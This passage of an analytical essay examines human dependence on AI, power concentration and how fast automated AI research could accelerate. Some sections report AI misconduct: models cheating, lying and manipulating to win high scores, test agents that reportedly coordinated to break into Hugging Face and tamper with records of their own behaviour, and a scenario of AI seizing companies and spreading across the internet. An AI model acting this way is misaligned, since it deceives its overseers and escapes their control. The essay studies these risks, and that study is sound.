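Kulveit and colleagues also cite a writer named Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning the wealth of one era does not guarantee control of the next. But the aristocrats did not starve, and some of their descendants are rich today, so the example supports a fear of losing relative power much better than a fear of destitution.

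Votes have a similar weakness. Politicians may still make the formal decisions while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what existing law means. Elections could then change the politicians without changing much else. Competition between states might weaken protections further. MacInnes and colleagues, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, warn that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

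Property, law and votes would protect people if AI systems reliably obeyed the law, including laws that cost their operators money. This is a good reply to the claim that people without work are bound to suffer. But the protection depends on the systems' aims, which people would have to verify before relying on it.

### Whether AI could be a good guardian

Dependence often goes well. Children rely on their parents for everything, and most come to little harm. Patients rely on surgeons whose work they can't judge. If AI systems cared about people as good parents care about their children, it might seem ungrateful to complain about depending on AI.

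But people know from billions of families how parents usually behave, and relatives, teachers and courts can step in when parents fail. Children also outgrow their dependence, whereas adults who depended on AI would not, and no outsider would be able to step in. Institutions that kept children or patients away from outsiders, such as some orphanages and asylums, have a much worse record than families or ordinary hospitals, even though many of their staff presumably meant well. The comparison with parents supports dependence that is supervised and temporary, but dependence on AI after a takeoff might be neither.

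It matters a great deal, then, whether people could know beforehand that an AI system would be a good guardian. That depends on how it would behave once nobody could stop it, but people can only test it before then. In most tests, a system that aimed for high scores would behave like one that cared about people, because good behaviour earns high scores. In Wiblin's summary of the lectures, Christiano argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

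Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation from one another coordinated to break into Hugging Face, an AI company, and tried to tamper with records of their own behaviour. The incident shows that a leading developer failed to foresee what its systems would do, which is worrying. But Christiano called the harm from this and similar events very small, according to BetaKit, so the incident doesn't show that people had permanently lost control of AI.

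Researchers may still find a way to verify what AI systems aim for. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be about 78%. But approaches to the same problem often fail for the same reason. And if developers could use only one of the three, they would have to know which one worked before relying on it. Patel says Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve the problem while they are rapidly improving one another. People would then need a reason to trust that solution, as they would with the AI-led safety work that Cotra discussed.

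Others are more reassured by how AI systems behave today. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. It surely matters somewhat, just as the islanders would learn something about the ship's owner from thirty years of deliveries. But developers can still retrain or switch off today's systems, so the systems' good behaviour is weak evidence of how AI would behave if nobody could do that.

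Nobody can currently verify that an AI system is a good guardian. This is the most important premise in the argument, and the one that research could most directly overturn. If people could verify it, most of the risk would disappear, and only someone with a republican view of freedom would still call dependence a bad position.

### Whether people could take the work back

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* described how people might lose control by relying on AI. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, he thought a sudden loss of power unlikely and expected trouble to build up in two ways. First, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" if the measure and the real goal diverge. A police force, for example, can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from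 reporting them. Second, training can favour "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down. In both cases, people would probably hand over more work in the meantime because their measurements would still look good.

In November 2026 Christiano focused on AI takeover, though reliance was part of his account. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he argued that AI systems that saw people as an obstacle would prefer people to be distracted and everything people rely on to be hacked or manipulated. These systems might first gain control of one company, then spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. A society that did most of its work through AI would give such systems more to seize and have fewer people who might notice.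 BetaKit reports that Christiano also saw risks in avoiding AI, because people who do without it may face rivals who use it.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a post by the blogger Zvi (2026), summarises an interview in which Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect that things are going wrong and respond in time. Even a company that did notice might not be able to afford to undo the damage. Pausing would also be risky, because someone might steal a powerful model while its developer held it back for safety.

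Zvi agrees that such a failure could snowball but suspects that many people don't believe it, and he lists several ways it might stop. An AI system that cheated to get a high score might have no further goal, or might decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice the problem before it became irreversible or too expensive to fix. So the claim that mistakes can't be corrected applies only to systems that keep expanding and stay hidden long enough, and nobody knows how common those would be.

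Another reply is that rival AI systems would restrain each other. Shapira debates this in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* with Prakash Narayanan, a commentator and former investment banker. Narayanan sees AI as a game with many players, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and expects the market to stop any one system from taking control of the future. He puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero, which is far more confident than his argument justifies. Rivalry probably would make it harder for one system to dominate, but a balance of power protects those strong enough to take part in it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers managed their rivalry over Africa by agreeing on rules for claiming its territory, and no Africans took part in the negotiations. Rival AI systems might compete for human support, but only while it was worth something to them.

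The most practical objection is that people could hand over the work in steps and reverse any step that went badly. A hospital group with ten departments might let AI run one of them for a year, keeping its doctors in practice and comparing the results. If the trial failed, doctors from the other nine departments could fill in. This would work well for the first few departments, but once the group had handed over nine, only one would still have doctors to lend. The last few steps would then not be reversible, even though each had looked reversible on its own. The group could avoid this by keeping enough doctors in practice throughout, but it would have to pay them for work that AI could do more cheaply.

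Governments could require such reserves, as aviation regulators require two pilots. Kulveit and colleagues expect that rules limiting AI will mostly be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them. They may be too pessimistic about rules that cost little. Keeping a few thousand engineers who can run a power grid by hand would be cheap compared with the value of the grid. But reserves could not replace everything AI did. If AI had let doctors treat ten times as many patients, for example, skilled doctors could not treat them all without it. People could probably preserve the ability to survive without AI, but not to live as they would with it. Whether they could use that ability would also depend on whether the AI systems, or the people in charge of them, let them.

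### AI systems with their own aims, and people who command them

People could depend on AI systems that pursue aims of their own, or on a few people whose orders the systems obey. Writers on AI often treat these as one problem, but the remedies for the two can conflict.

In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist due to teach public policy at Harvard, is fairly relaxed about rogue superintelligence. He worries mainly that a handful of companies will use very powerful AI and enfeeble the public. He would therefore like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. A system that does exactly what its owner wants won't go rogue, but the public has no protection from the owner.

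| | AI systems with their own aims | A few people who command AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the public cannot verify | How the systems will act once nobody can stop them | Whether the commanders and their successors will remain well disposed |
| What might still limit the harm | Little, if the systems can maintain themselves | The commanders need a habitable planet, grow old and may fall out with each other |
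| Effect of making AI reliably obedient | Removes most of the danger | Leaves the danger or increases it |
| Most direct remedy | Research on verifying and controlling AI | Dividing control among many people and institutions |

Existing limits on the powerful may not hold. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. But they also note that AI might spread widely enough to preserve the balance of power.

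A small number of people already control AI development. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow it. He meant this as encouragement, because so few people would have to agree, but it also means that everyone else depends on what those few decide.

Dependence on the people who command AI systems is more familiar than dependence on the systems themselves, and societies have centuries of experience in limiting rulers. But it could turn into dependence on the systems, because the people in command may be no better than anyone else at checking what the systems do. Casper's preference for less alignment research is therefore hard to accept unless companies also stop building more capable systems, and he does support a pause. If companies keep building them, leaving the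 systems' aims unreliable would put the public at risk from the systems without making the owners any more accountable.

### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

None of the five premises is about speed, and Kulveit and colleagues developed their version of the argument for a world in which AI improves step by step. In another post, Zvi uses "point of no return" for the time after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. He thinks people would gradually lose the ability to change course, so they might pass that point without any event to mark it.

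A slow takeoff would be worse in some ways. If a trade stopped training newcomers and each member worked for forty years, it would lose about a fortieth of its members in the first year and all of them within forty. After a takeoff lasting one year, nearly every farmer, nurse and engineer would still know how to do the job. A forty-year takeoff might give people plenty of time to correct mistakes but leave nobody who knew the old way of working.

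A fast takeoff would leave less time to test AI before relying on it. A hospital might want to compare AI with its doctors for a year before handing over the next department, but if the AI changes completely every month, the results will describe a system the hospital no longer uses. Legislatures, courts and safety researchers would have the same problem. This weakens the two most practical replies, that people could hand over the work in reversible steps and that they could correct mistakes as they appeared. A fast takeoff also makes it more likely that one company or country will get so far ahead that rivals can't restrain it.

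## How a small lead becomes a large one

A takeoff could widen three gaps: between AI systems and unaided people, between one developer and another, and between people who can use the best systems and people who can't. Whether rivals could still restrain a leading company depends on the second gap. The three can change independently. If a company let anyone download its best model, its rivals would catch up almost at once and many of its customers could run the model themselves, but people working without AI would be as far behind as ever. If a government restricted the same model to one laboratory, the public would fall behind the laboratory's staff, though the model would be no more capable than before.

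### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that two developers each double the capability of their systems every six months, on some agreed measure, and that one is six months ahead. Its systems are then twice as capable as its rival's, and they stay twice as capable as long as both developers keep that pace. If the leader instead doubles three times a year while its rival doubles twice, the ratio between their systems' capabilities doubles every year. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising, perhaps because its AI systems do more and more of its research, the ratio grows faster still. The table shows how many times as capable as the rival's systems the leader's would be, with the rival doubling twice a year throughout.

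| Time | Leader doubles twice a year | Leader doubles three times a year | Leader doubles three times in the first year, four in the second, five in the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 1 year | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| After 2 years | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| After 3 years | 2 | 16 | 128 |

If the leader doubles a times a year and the rival b times, both at steady rates, the ratio between them after t years is its starting value times 2^((a − b)t). At a ratio of 128, the leader is seven doublings ahead, so a rival that doubles twice a year would need three and a half years to reach the leader's current level.

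*Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If those rates held, Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year, and tenfold in about eight years. They could not hold that long, because Anthropic already spends close to $40 billion a year, and fourfold growth would take that past the output of the world economy within six years. A modest difference in steady growth rates takes years to produce a large lead, and it can just as easily help a company that starts behind.

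A lead can also come to represent more progress while staying the same length in time. Suppose a company is four months ahead of a rival, and each company's progress speeds up tenfold once its systems can do all its research. The leader speeds up first, and in the four months before the rival does, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. Once both are moving ten times as fast, the rival is still four months behind, but the gap has grown from four months of progress at the old pace to 40. With a hundredfold speed-up, it would grow to about 33 years.

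Pausing for safety also gives up more progress as development speeds up. If the leader stops for a three-month safety review at the old pace, it gives up three months of progress. At ten times that pace, it gives up what used to be 30 months of progress, and its lead over an equally fast rival shrinks from 40 months to ten, measured at the old pace. If it kept developing during the review, its newest system would be 30 of those months ahead of the reviewed one by the time the reviewers approved it. To keep that gap to three months, they would have to finish in about nine days. AI might help them read and test faster, but they could not finish in nine days if they had to observe the system's behavior over several weeks.

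### What lets AI systems pull away from people

Some of AI's advantages over people would come from its being software. A company can copy a trained system onto as many suitable chips as it has. A system that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as someone with a 40-hour week. AI systems can also work faster than people, so one that is ten times as fast could do ten weeks of programming in a week, as long as it didn't have to wait for anything else.

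Copies could also share what they learn. When a surgeon masters a difficult operation, every other surgeon still has to learn it separately. An AI developer could train the next version on the experience of millions of copies, then update every copy to that version. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* suggests that AI systems might acquire missing skills very quickly this way. But the copies would pick up one another's mistakes too, and there is little to learn from some experience.

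### How many researchers one company could run

To see how much copying could matter, Chan and colleagues estimate how large a research workforce one developer could run on its existing chips. They calculate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, per day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per working day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

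The estimate needs several assumptions, only some of which Chan and colleagues spell out:

- AI systems have reached the level of top human researchers. They are not there yet, since GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.
- Expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's systems.
- The number of tokens used on a benchmark is a fair guide to the number needed for real research.
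- The company uses all the compute it has for running models on research and none of it on customers. If it set aside a tenth for research, the estimate would fall to 2 million.
- A day's work by one copy is as useful as a day's work by another, however many copies are running.

The figure already includes night work, because it is based on the tokens a company can generate in 24 hours. It also doesn't depend much on how fast each AI runs, since a company could use the same tokens to run 20 million AI researchers at an ordinary pace or 2 million at ten times that pace.

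Chan and colleagues follow the method of Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI counted only work on tasks that AI could already do, and it converted tokens into work in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and equates OpenAI's tokens to 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a software task that takes a person an hour, between 100,000 and a million, and gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Some older estimates divide a company's computing power by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers.

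These estimates vary too widely for anyone to rely on the figure of 20 million. But Epoch AI estimates that the frontier companies employ around 10,000 people in total, so even the lowest of the main estimates would be a tenfold increase. If AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, one company could probably have far more research labour than the whole industry has now, though its progress would not speed up in proportion.

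The workforce could also grow after that. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the amount of work a fixed budget buys would grow a hundredfold in less than two years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow by as much. Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, so a company that bought no new chips would have to wait longer.

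### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter on this question.

The most important condition is that the takeoff is short compared with the leader's head start. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival one year behind would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader, but if the takeoff lasted a month, the leader could finish before the rival began. Even a rival that began before the leader finished could be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence, because the leader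 would progress fastest at the end.

For a small lead to become a large one, the leader's ideas also have to spread slowly, and governments must not seize the project or regulate away its gains. It helps if staying ahead gets easier as the lead grows. It also helps if AI solves the problem of loyalty, since a group trying to dominate the world has to worry that some members will leave or talk.

A project might have such an advantage and not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949 but did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Readers commenting on KatjaGrace's guide disagree about whether it could have succeeded. One points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than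 a group of people to use its advantage to establish a singleton, his term for a single agency able to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000, which shows that better sensors and munitions can matter a great deal. But the coalition had already built its weapons, had spent months moving them to the region, and had far larger economies behind it than Iraq did. A company with better weapon designs would still have to manufacture the weapons, unless it could do enough damage through computers alone. A crushing victory can also fall well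 short of domination, since Saddam Hussein was still in power when the war ended.

### Hanson's objection

In a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to redesign itself could improve so quickly that a single project would overtake everyone else. His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, thought that machine intelligence might eventually let the world economy double within months or even weeks, but he expected many projects to share in that growth.

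Hanson's main argument was that ability depends on a huge number of tools and pieces of knowledge, which come from many places. A project that keeps to itself has to produce all its own improvements, while one that trades can use everyone's. Farming and industry each raised growth enormously, and the first regions to adopt them gained a great deal, but no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson also discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools that would help it build better tools. The plan resembles a self-improving AI project, but other companies took up the ideas and the laboratory never dominated the industry.

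Events since then support part of Hanson's view. Several AI companies have stayed within months of one another and learned a lot from each other's work. But progress has come largely from a few general training methods that only a handful of companies can afford to use at full scale, so ability is concentrated in fewer companies than his account would suggest. His argument also depends on the leader needing outsiders. KatjaGrace notes that until AI systems do most of the work of improving themselves, most improvements come from the rest of the world, which must then be advancing about as fast as the leader. A company that could produce most improvements itself would have less need to trade.

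Christiano quantified a similar objection in a 2014 guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, making its budget worth $10 trillion, and he thought this unlikely. Budgets have grown since then. A company that spends $40 billion a year, as Anthropic does on compute, would reach the same $10 trillion with a 250-fold rise, which is still an enormous jump.

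One reader replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war. He expected governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets before the firm could take everyone else's. But he accepted that an abrupt change in which resources mattered could change this outcome. If AI research suddenly made up most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90%.

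### Imitation, theft and open models

Kokotajlo (2019) argues that even a gradual takeoff could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. He first describes the opposing view that AI would spread as the Industrial Revolution did, through trade and stolen technology, and that weaker powers would form coalitions against the front-runner.

Rivals can imitate a leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers or training their own models on its models' answers. They could catch up at once by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But if the leader were progressing ten times as fast as before, a model stolen a month ago would already be behind by what used to be ten months of progress. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could also run only a tenth as many copies. The leader also doesn't have to sell access to its best systems. Investors might fund it for several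 years while it kept them to itself, if they believed it was close to something immensely valuable.

Imitation and theft help rival developers but do little for people who work without AI. They may make those people less safe, because a company that fears losing its lead has more reason to cut a safety review short.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reach far more people. Epoch AI measured how far they trail closed models on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long ago a closed model had first outscored that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

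This was a lenient test. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. On an average day, the best closed model was 8 points ahead, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

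Other measurements give a similar range. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was well ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

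The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, although some private testers run open models through outside services that may make them perform worse. Companies also keep some of their best models for internal use, so these comparisons can't include them. For publicly available models, most of the evidence fits a lag of roughly four to eight months. If the lag stayed at six months while the leaders moved ten times as fast, it would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace.

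Open models and falling prices help small developers and people who could not otherwise afford or obtain a capable system. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost less than $80 in a year. The best systems will be able to do more by then, so people who use last year's best at the lower price will still be behind. Neither open models nor lower prices help someone who has to compete without AI, and both are likely to give that person more competitors.

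### Defence and power

Defences can protect people who don't use AI without making them more capable. If a company uses AI to find and repair a flaw in a phone's software, the repair protects owners who have never used AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress could even make the world more stable in fields where defenders have the advantage. But they note that human procedures can slow defenders down even in cybersecurity. A hospital that takes three months to install a repair is exposed for three months, however quickly an AI system wrote it. If attackers' tools were improving ten times as fast as before, they would improve as much in those three months as they used to in 30. People protected in this way also depend on whoever supplies the protection.

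Greater capability does not automatically bring greater power. KatjaGrace imagines an AI program whose copies can together do far more than the rest of humanity. The program still has no decisive strategic advantage, because different owners control the copies and use them for different ends. *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly distinguishes catching up in capability from catching up economically, and raises the possibility that an early lead could compound. A country could match another's models and still fall behind if the other country had already won most of the customers and could afford many more chips. Many people had concluded that leads in AI soon disappear after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, because R1 appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

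Dividing control of AI among many owners protects the owners from one another more than it protects unaided people. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a page introducing Bostrom's book, compares people's position after the arrival of superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Gorillas became no safer when guns spread from a few human societies to nearly all of them. They are safest where people have decided to protect them. People do have one advantage that gorillas lacked. They move first, because they build the AI systems, own the data centres and write the laws about who may use them.

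## When automated research speeds itself up

A company whose AI does all its research will keep speeding up only if the AI gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Otherwise, the company might need all its extra AI researchers just to maintain its old pace. Good did not work out whether the AI would improve fast enough.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress in AI software could either speed up or slow down once AI does the research. They imagine an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress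 slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling takes three papers, which two systems finish in a month and a half. The third takes just over a month. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

### What r measures

Economists have a standard model of innovation that puts this into an equation. AI researchers often call it the Jones model, after the economist Charles Jones. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a company gets out of a given set of chips, and let E stand for research effort. The growth rate of A, written g, is then

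g = c · E^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the research effort doubles the pace. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and at 0.6 twice the effort raises the pace by only about half. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency of the software halves the pace that the same research effort can achieve.

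While people do the research, E grows only as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

g = constant · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. So the pace rises if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. It equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the imaginary company, r is about 0.6 when the number of papers per doubling triples each time, and about 1.7 when it grows by half.

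If r is 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so acceleration can't sustain itself, but progress can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so after the first month the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

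### How soon the pace could rise tenfold

When r is above 1, the model gives a date for any given speed-up. Write φ for λ − β, which is the same as λ(1 − 1/r). Because the pace is proportional to A^φ, it grows at φ times the rate at which A grows. The pace after t years is then

g(t) = g0 / (1 − φ · g0 · t)

where g0 is the pace at the moment of full automation, as a continuous yearly rate. To get g0, take the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, which is 1.10 if software becomes three times as efficient each year and 1.79 if it becomes six times as efficient. The pace has risen k-fold after (1 − 1/k) / (φ · g0) years.

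Suppose r is 1.5 and λ is 1, so φ is one third. If software starts out improving threefold a year, the pace of improvement is ten times as high after 0.9 / (0.333 × 1.10), or about 2.5 years. If it starts at sixfold a year, this takes about 1.5 years. In both cases, software is by then a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but λ also affects how quickly. If r stays at 1.5 and λ falls to 0.6, the wait from a threefold start grows from 2.5 years to about four years.

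The formula soon gives results that nobody should believe. In the threefold case, the pace takes two and a half years to rise tenfold, three more months to reach a hundred times its starting level, and another ten days to become infinite. By then the model is no longer valid. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that even infinitely many brilliant AI researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Economists built the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A company that adds millions of AI researchers within months is far outside those conditions, so the model may mislead well before the pace becomes infinite.

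### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of r come from research by people. If the research behind some kind of software doubled over a period while its efficiency doubled one and a half times, r was 1.5. Eth and Davidson report results that Epoch AI obtained this way. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, and 0.8 for computer chess. It was 1.1 and 3.5 for two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, which are less relevant to modern AI.

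Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report their central values as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, which matter most here, is about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so they are consistent with both fading and rapidly accelerating progress.

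These intervals understate the uncertainty because they don't account for errors in measuring research effort and progress. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers. For language models, they counted papers on language processing and deep learning, which leaves out work from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a kind of shortcut between layers that owes much to computer vision. Counting every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, because most of them did nothing for language models. Ho and Whitfill also had only a single average growth rate for each field's output, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

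They also tried a measure of research that combines OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year on the estimate they used, which makes r slightly less than 1. Counting papers instead gave a value well above 1 for the same kind of AI. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below, so the available data can't settle which will happen. But OpenAI also learned from outside researchers, whose numbers probably grew more slowly than its own staff. Including them would lower the growth in research inputs and raise r.

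Chan and colleagues use the estimates from paper counts to ask how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start, which is a little over sixfold a year. Each doubling raises the pace by about 31%, so the next takes 76% as long. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times what it was at the start.

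This is close to the 1.5 years in the worked example with a sixfold start, although the inputs differ. Chan and colleagues use a lower r, which slows the acceleration, and a higher λ, which speeds it up. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if nobody duplicated anyone's work and each newcomer made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They hope the data give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. With r still at 1.4, a λ of 1 would lengthen the wait for a tenfold pace to about 21 months, and a λ of 0.6 to almost three years.

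The estimate of 1.5 years is cautious in another way, because it starts from today's pace, and a company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might speed up at once. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could differ from the estimates. Companies used rapidly growing amounts of compute during the years the data cover, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from the added compute. That would make r lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and counting these would raise r.

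The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. This is exact if research only makes AI cheaper to run, since halving the cost of running a system lets a company run twice as many copies. If research also makes the systems more capable, the equivalence is a guess. Chan and colleagues note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. An improvement that turned mediocre AI researchers into brilliant ones could therefore be worth far more than extra copies.

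### Why estimates of software progress differ so widely

How long it takes to reach a tenfold pace depends on how fast software is improving when AI takes over the research, and nobody knows this rate precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of the same capability. The central estimates range from threefold to about twentyfold a year, and their error ranges together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies that interval to the worked example, keeping r at 1.5 and λ at 1.

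| Gain in software efficiency per year at the start | Time for efficiency to double | Time until the pace is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.2 years |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 8 months |

The range is wide partly because data is scarce. To estimate the gain, researchers need to know when a company released each model, how capable it was and how much compute went into training it. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy after a few years. With so few usable models, one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than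 200 million-fold a year.

Some researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once instead of relying on single pairs. This requires assumptions about how compute, capability and time are related. One such model, which gave a threefold gain per year, assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Companies' software actually differs in quality, and according to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower.

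The estimates also vary with the kind of software and the kind of efficiency. Eth and Davidson collect doubling times of about 16 months for training image-recognition systems, 8 months for training language models and 25 days for training a system to play the video game Dota. For the cost of running language models, they cite an informal estimate of 3.6 months, which includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins as well as better software. They settle on about six months for language models, between the figures for training and running them. That figure leaves out some of the gains from work after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers.

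A gain in efficiency may not come from a better algorithm. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. It looks about thirty times as efficient only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI suggests that better training data may explain much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress.

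Some improvements also help more when developers use more compute. In one experiment, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in very small training runs. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continued to the scale of large modern models, a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because the largest runs in the experiment used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of those models. But if it is even roughly right, developers got much of the measured gain by using more compute with a few old ideas.

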